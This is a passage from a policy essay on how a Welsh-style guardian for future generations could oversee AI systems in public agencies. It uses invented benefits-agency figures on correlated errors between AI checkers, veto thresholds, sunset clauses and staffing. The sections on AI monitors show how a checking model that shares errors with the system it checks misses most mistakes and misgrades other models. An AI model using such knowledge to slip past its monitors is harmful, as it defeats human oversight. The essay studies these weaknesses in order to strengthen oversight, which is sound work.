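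The benefits agency can illustrate what this would mean for a guardian. If two checkers get shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of yes-or-no decisions wrong, and their errors have correlation $r$, the share that both get wrong is

$$p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The agency's AI system would get 20,000 claims a year wrong at the earlier error rate of 2 per cent. The table compares caseworkers who get 5 per cent wrong with a second AI model that is as accurate as the agency's system.

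| Second check | Wrong decisions it catches | Correct decisions it questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI model with independent errors | 19,600 | 19,600 |
| AI model with a correlation of 0.77 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Caseworkers with a correlation of 0.2 | 12,900 | 42,900 |

The caseworkers are less accurate than either AI model, but they catch almost three times as many mistakes as the model with correlated errors. They also raise many more false alarms. These figures are only an illustration. The correlation of 0.77 comes from forecasts by older models, and the figure for caseworkers assumes that their errors are no more correlated with the AI system's than human forecasters' errors are with each other's. Nobody appears to have measured either correlation for benefit claims.

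Shared errors can also distort a guardian's estimate of a system's accuracy. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated less accurate models because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. It also underrated models more accurate than itself. A guardian using a weak model might therefore accuse the agency of errors it hadn't made, and a guardian using an excellent model might still miss important errors.

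The danger for an individual is that every institution repeats the same mistake. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each chose an AI model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 per cent if each employer had picked a quarter of them independently at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. But if the agency wrongly refused a claim, the claimant could lose an AI-assisted appeal for the same reason, and a guardian that used AI might miss the mistake too.

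### A refusal that does more harm than the system

Suppose the guardian found the errors anyway and considered ordering the agency to switch the system off. It would have to compare the wrong decisions it would prevent with the claims that nobody would decide. If people could decide $K$ claims a year with an error rate of 5 per cent, and an undecided claim did as much harm as a wrong decision, switching off would do less harm only if the system's error rate were above

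$$e^* = 1 - 0.95 \times \frac{K}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

| Caseworkers available | Claims they can decide in a year | Error rate at which switching off becomes better |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 5% |
| 300 | 300,000 | 72% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 91% |
| 50 | 50,000 | 95% |

With its original staff, the agency could switch off a system that got 8 per cent of claims wrong and leave claimants better off. If it had just 50 caseworkers, it would have to accept almost any error rate. A late decision often does less harm than a wrong one, but even at half the harm, switching the system off would help claimants only if it got more than about 48 per cent of claims wrong. Training recruits during the year would lower that threshold further, but too late to help the first claimants.

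A veto is useful partly because agencies expect the guardian to use it. If managers knew the guardian could never use its veto, they would have little reason to improve their plans. The public would probably also blame the guardian for a veto that left claimants unpaid, since the harm would be in the news that day and the benefit, preserving choices for people in 2080, would come decades later.

These figures come from an invented case, and the evidence from real governments is more mixed. The Pentagon dropped Claude, but mostly by switching to other AI models. A state may well be able to refuse a particular system long after it can no longer refuse AI altogether. The guardian would then still have some influence, because it could demand a better supplier or stop an agency from automating anything else.

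### A government with less need of its citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* also explains why a government might stop listening to a guardian. States have needed their people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave governments a reason besides elections to educate people and extend their political rights. If AI did most of the work and companies that used it paid most of the taxes, governments would lose less by neglecting their citizens. AI could also help governments predict and prevent protests.

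The paper compares a state that depends on AI with rentier states, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. Some rentier states have given their people money and services but little say in government.

People not yet born cannot withhold taxes or go on strike, so their guardian depends on living citizens who care about them and whom the government cannot ignore. If those citizens lost their influence, the guardian would lose its most important supporters. It also depends on officials who obey its veto. If AI agents made government payments, a minister who wanted to ignore a veto would need fewer people to cooperate.

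Rentier states exist, but predicting the effects of AI from them is an inference, and one that is easy to overstate. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on services and public-sector jobs for their citizens. Those two countries better illustrate how a state can look after people fairly well without letting them choose their rulers.

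Norway is a counterexample. It was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners are another, since most no longer do paid work, yet parties compete for their votes. Elections may therefore protect citizens whose work the state no longer needs, as long as the elections remain fair. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, also points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Of the five ways a guardian could fail, this one has the least direct evidence, though it would be the hardest to repair.

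### Twenty-three staff for 56 public bodies

The guardian's office is small. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Annual Report 2024-2025* records the equivalent of 23 full-time staff over the year. The Act then covered 56 public bodies, so the office had about two working days of staff time a week for each, including time spent on accounts and letters from the public.

The office received £1.68 million for running costs that year, about 11 per cent less than it had asked for. The invented benefits agency would save that much in 16 days. The money comes from the Welsh Government, which the commissioner monitors.

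Walker, the commissioner, told the Senedd's *Equality and Social Justice Committee* (2026) in February 2026 that the office had received no new money when eight more bodies came under the Act. It still had to plan from one annual budget to the next, usually with the standard 2 per cent increase. It had raised £2.9 million from other sources over nine years, mainly through a leadership programme for young people. The programme's sponsors include the Welsh Government and Natural Resources Wales, both of which the commissioner oversees. There is no sign that this has influenced the office, but a guardian with power over AI contracts should not accept money from AI suppliers.

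Heledd Morgan, one of the commissioner's directors, told the committee that there was "only so much capacity in our office" for AI. The office has therefore mostly brought other organisations together. It recommended that the government set up a dedicated AI resource, and the government has since created an Office for Artificial Intelligence. The commissioner's office also advises a group of public-sector leaders on AI and helped with an online course for public servants. This work is sensible for a small team, but it falls well short of auditing an AI system.

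The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) lists AI as a "critical focus". The office's own use of AI has received less attention. Its 2024-25 report included a plan to begin writing internal principles for the ethical use of AI.

AI would increase the guardian's workload because agencies can change software much faster than they can retrain staff. If each of the 55 bodies now under the Act updated one AI system a week, and each update took half a day to examine, the work would occupy six or seven people. The guardian could ignore most updates, but someone would still have to decide which ones to examine.

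### How AI could make the guardian stronger

Supporters of AI could reply that AI solves this problem. An AI model can read a million benefit decisions, which an office of 23 people cannot do. It could compare each decision with the evidence, search every contract for a missing exit clause and notice when an agency's staff numbers start to fall. A guardian has never been able to examine everything a government does, so even an imperfect search could be a great improvement. *Gradual Disempowerment* itself suggests developing AI delegates that represent people's interests and can keep up with automated competitors.

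In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that very capable AI could make a state too powerful for its citizens to control or too weak to govern. They recommend institutions that combine AI with meaningful human oversight. A guardian would fit that description if it used AI to find problems and had people judge them.

For this to work, the guardian would need direct access to the original evidence, because a better analysis of a misleading summary would still be misleading. It would also need people to examine the AI's findings. In the example with correlated errors, the agency's and the guardian's models would give different answers on about 9,000 claims a year. If each caseworker could review 1,000 claims a year, this would take nine caseworkers, more than a third of the Welsh office's staff. Both models would still make the same wrong decision on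 about 15,500 claims, and only a separate check by people could reveal how many of these errors there were.

The guardian would also need the power to make an agency act on its findings. Bullock and colleagues describe an evaluation of an AI model that a tax department used to detect fraud. Inspections confirmed that firms the model identified as fraudulent did not exist, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for tracking the warnings and acting on them. This is only one case, but a guardian that could issue 9,000 warnings without the power to compel a response would probably have a similar problem.

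AI would help most with results that a person can check quickly. A model might search 1,500 contracts and flag 200 as having no transition period. An official could verify each of those in a few minutes and read a random sample of the other 1,300 to check for any the model missed. Asking a model whether a delegation was safe and accepting the answer would be riskier. If the guardian did that regularly and stopped employing people who could reach their own conclusions, its own reliance on AI would need a reversibility audit.

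### What a law could protect

Putting the guardian in the constitution would stop a government from abolishing it by ordinary vote soon after an unwelcome refusal. This protection is limited, as Hungary shows, because a party with enough seats can replace the constitution. Making the guardian very hard to abolish would also restrict the later generations whose freedom it is meant to protect.

A milder rule would let a simple majority abolish the guardian in two votes with an election between them. This would stop a single angry parliament from abolishing it, but not a majority that survived the election. Israel's commission stopped working when nobody filled the vacancy, so the law should also keep an outgoing guardian in office until parliament appoints a successor. These rules would not help a guardian that had lost its sources of information or could not refuse anything without doing too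 much harm.

The guardian could also lose money and experts to one crisis after another until nobody is left who could do its work. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that this happens to institutions that work on long-term problems unless their funding is protected. It recommends giving them constitutionally protected budgets that only a supermajority could change.

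The paper's outlook is pessimistic for safeguards that depend on people challenging AI decisions, because these safeguards require the skills that automation erodes. In its simulation, people's capacity to govern falls too low to recover in 15 to 20 years without safeguards and in 25 to 35 years with them. The simulation assumes much more capable AI, so these figures are not forecasts. If the argument is right, a guardian would mainly delay this loss, which would still be valuable if a government used the time to rebuild its staff.

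A parliamentary committee could set the guardian's budget for five years at a time. If the office were funded by a share of the savings from automation, the guardian would earn money by approving delegations. One per cent of the benefits agency's savings, for example, would bring in £380,000 a year. A fixed fee for each audit, whatever the verdict, would avoid that problem.

Some of the money should pay for staff who can work without AI. Two caseworkers could decide a random sample of 2,000 claims a year from the original evidence. This would cost £80,000, or about 5 per cent of the Welsh office's budget. If an experienced colleague settled any disagreements, the guardian could use the sample to estimate the AI system's error rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. The guardian should find some of these claimants itself, such as through advice centres, because a list from the agency's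 system would leave out anyone whose claim the system had lost.

A guardian might also become too cautious or too friendly with ministers. Walker told the Senedd committee that he would wait for the new government's programme before deciding the subject of his next review. That is reasonable for an adviser who wants to be useful, but it would be a weakness if nobody else could begin a review of AI. A law could also let the state auditor, a third of the members of parliament and the representatives of an agency's staff begin one, with a limit of one such review per agency each year. The extra reviewers would add little if they all used the same data and models, so at least one should collect evidence by hand.

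### Sunset clauses and the fear of stopping

Under a sunset clause, the authorisation for an AI system would lapse on a set date unless parliament renewed it. If it lapsed, the function would return to people. A government that wanted to keep the system would therefore have to defend it every few years instead of waiting for somebody to object.

The obvious weakness of the expiry clause is that no parliament will let an authorisation lapse if the state would stop working without it. If the benefits agency had 100 caseworkers when the authorisation ran out, they could decide about 8,300 of each month's claims, and the other 75,000 would join a queue. Members of parliament would renew the system without much debate, whatever the guardian had found. The clause would then do more harm than good if people took each renewal as proof that parliament had examined the system.

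A gradual lapse would be more credible. The AI system would keep running, but the agency would have to return a growing share of claims to people. Suppose 50 caseworkers decided claims and another 50 each trained two recruits every six months. Each round of training would add 100 caseworkers, who could take over another tenth of the claims. People's share would rise from 5 to 95 per cent in four and a half years, reversing the nine steps of the earlier automation.

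No claimant would have to miss a payment, and parliament could renew the authorisation at any point. Each step would add £4 million a year in wages, so ministers would still prefer to renew. But a parliament that disliked the system could afford to let the authorisation lapse. A gradual lapse would not help if the system were causing serious harm, because most claimants would have to wait years for a human decision.

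The clause would fail completely if the agency had no trained caseworkers left. If the agency failed a drill, a better penalty than forbidding renewal would be to stop it from automating anything else and make it spend part of its savings on trained staff until it passed. An agency that failed would be the one that could least do without its system, so parliament would find a way around any rule that made renewal depend on passing a recent drill.

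A shorter authorisation would also preserve more of the reserve staff, but it would require more frequent votes. At the earlier rate of staff losses, a reserve of 100 caseworkers would fall to 59 by the end of a five-year authorisation, compared with 81 by the end of a two-year one. No government appears to have tried a gradual lapse for an AI system, so somebody would need to test the design on a minor function first.

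### Why the guardian should come first

The same legal power can be strong or worthless depending on when a state creates it. If a guardian began work while the benefits agency had 1,000 caseworkers, it could credibly threaten to switch off any AI system that did worse than they did. If it began after the agency had cut its staff to 50, it could use that power only against a system that got nearly everything wrong, even if it had better lawyers or its founding law had passed with a larger majority.

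*Position* similarly argues that governments should pass laws to tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. Norway's experience with oil gives the idea some support, since its democratic institutions came before the oil money, but one country is not much evidence.

The timetable could be tight. Wales passed its Act in 2015, the commissioner's office opened in February 2016, and the later review of the Welsh Government took about a year. If a country started automating on the UAE's two-year timetable and setting up a guardian at the Welsh pace on the same day, it might reach its automation target at about the time the guardian finished its first review.

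Creating the guardian early is politically difficult because, before an agency automates, few voters can see a problem and the guardian looks like an expense with no purpose. South Korea's parliament approved the extra money for disaster recovery only after the fire in Daejeon. But before automation, no finance minister has spent the savings from it, so fewer people have a reason to oppose the guardian. A legislature not ready to create a new office could at least pass the provision that lets the agency return to human decisions, and ask its auditor to count the trained staff each year.

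A state that already depends on AI would need to introduce the guardian's powers in a different order. It should start with those the guardian could use without interrupting payments, such as stopping further layoffs, requiring a second supplier and directing part of the savings to training. The veto could then take effect one function at a time, as each agency showed in a drill that people could do enough of the work to make a refusal possible.
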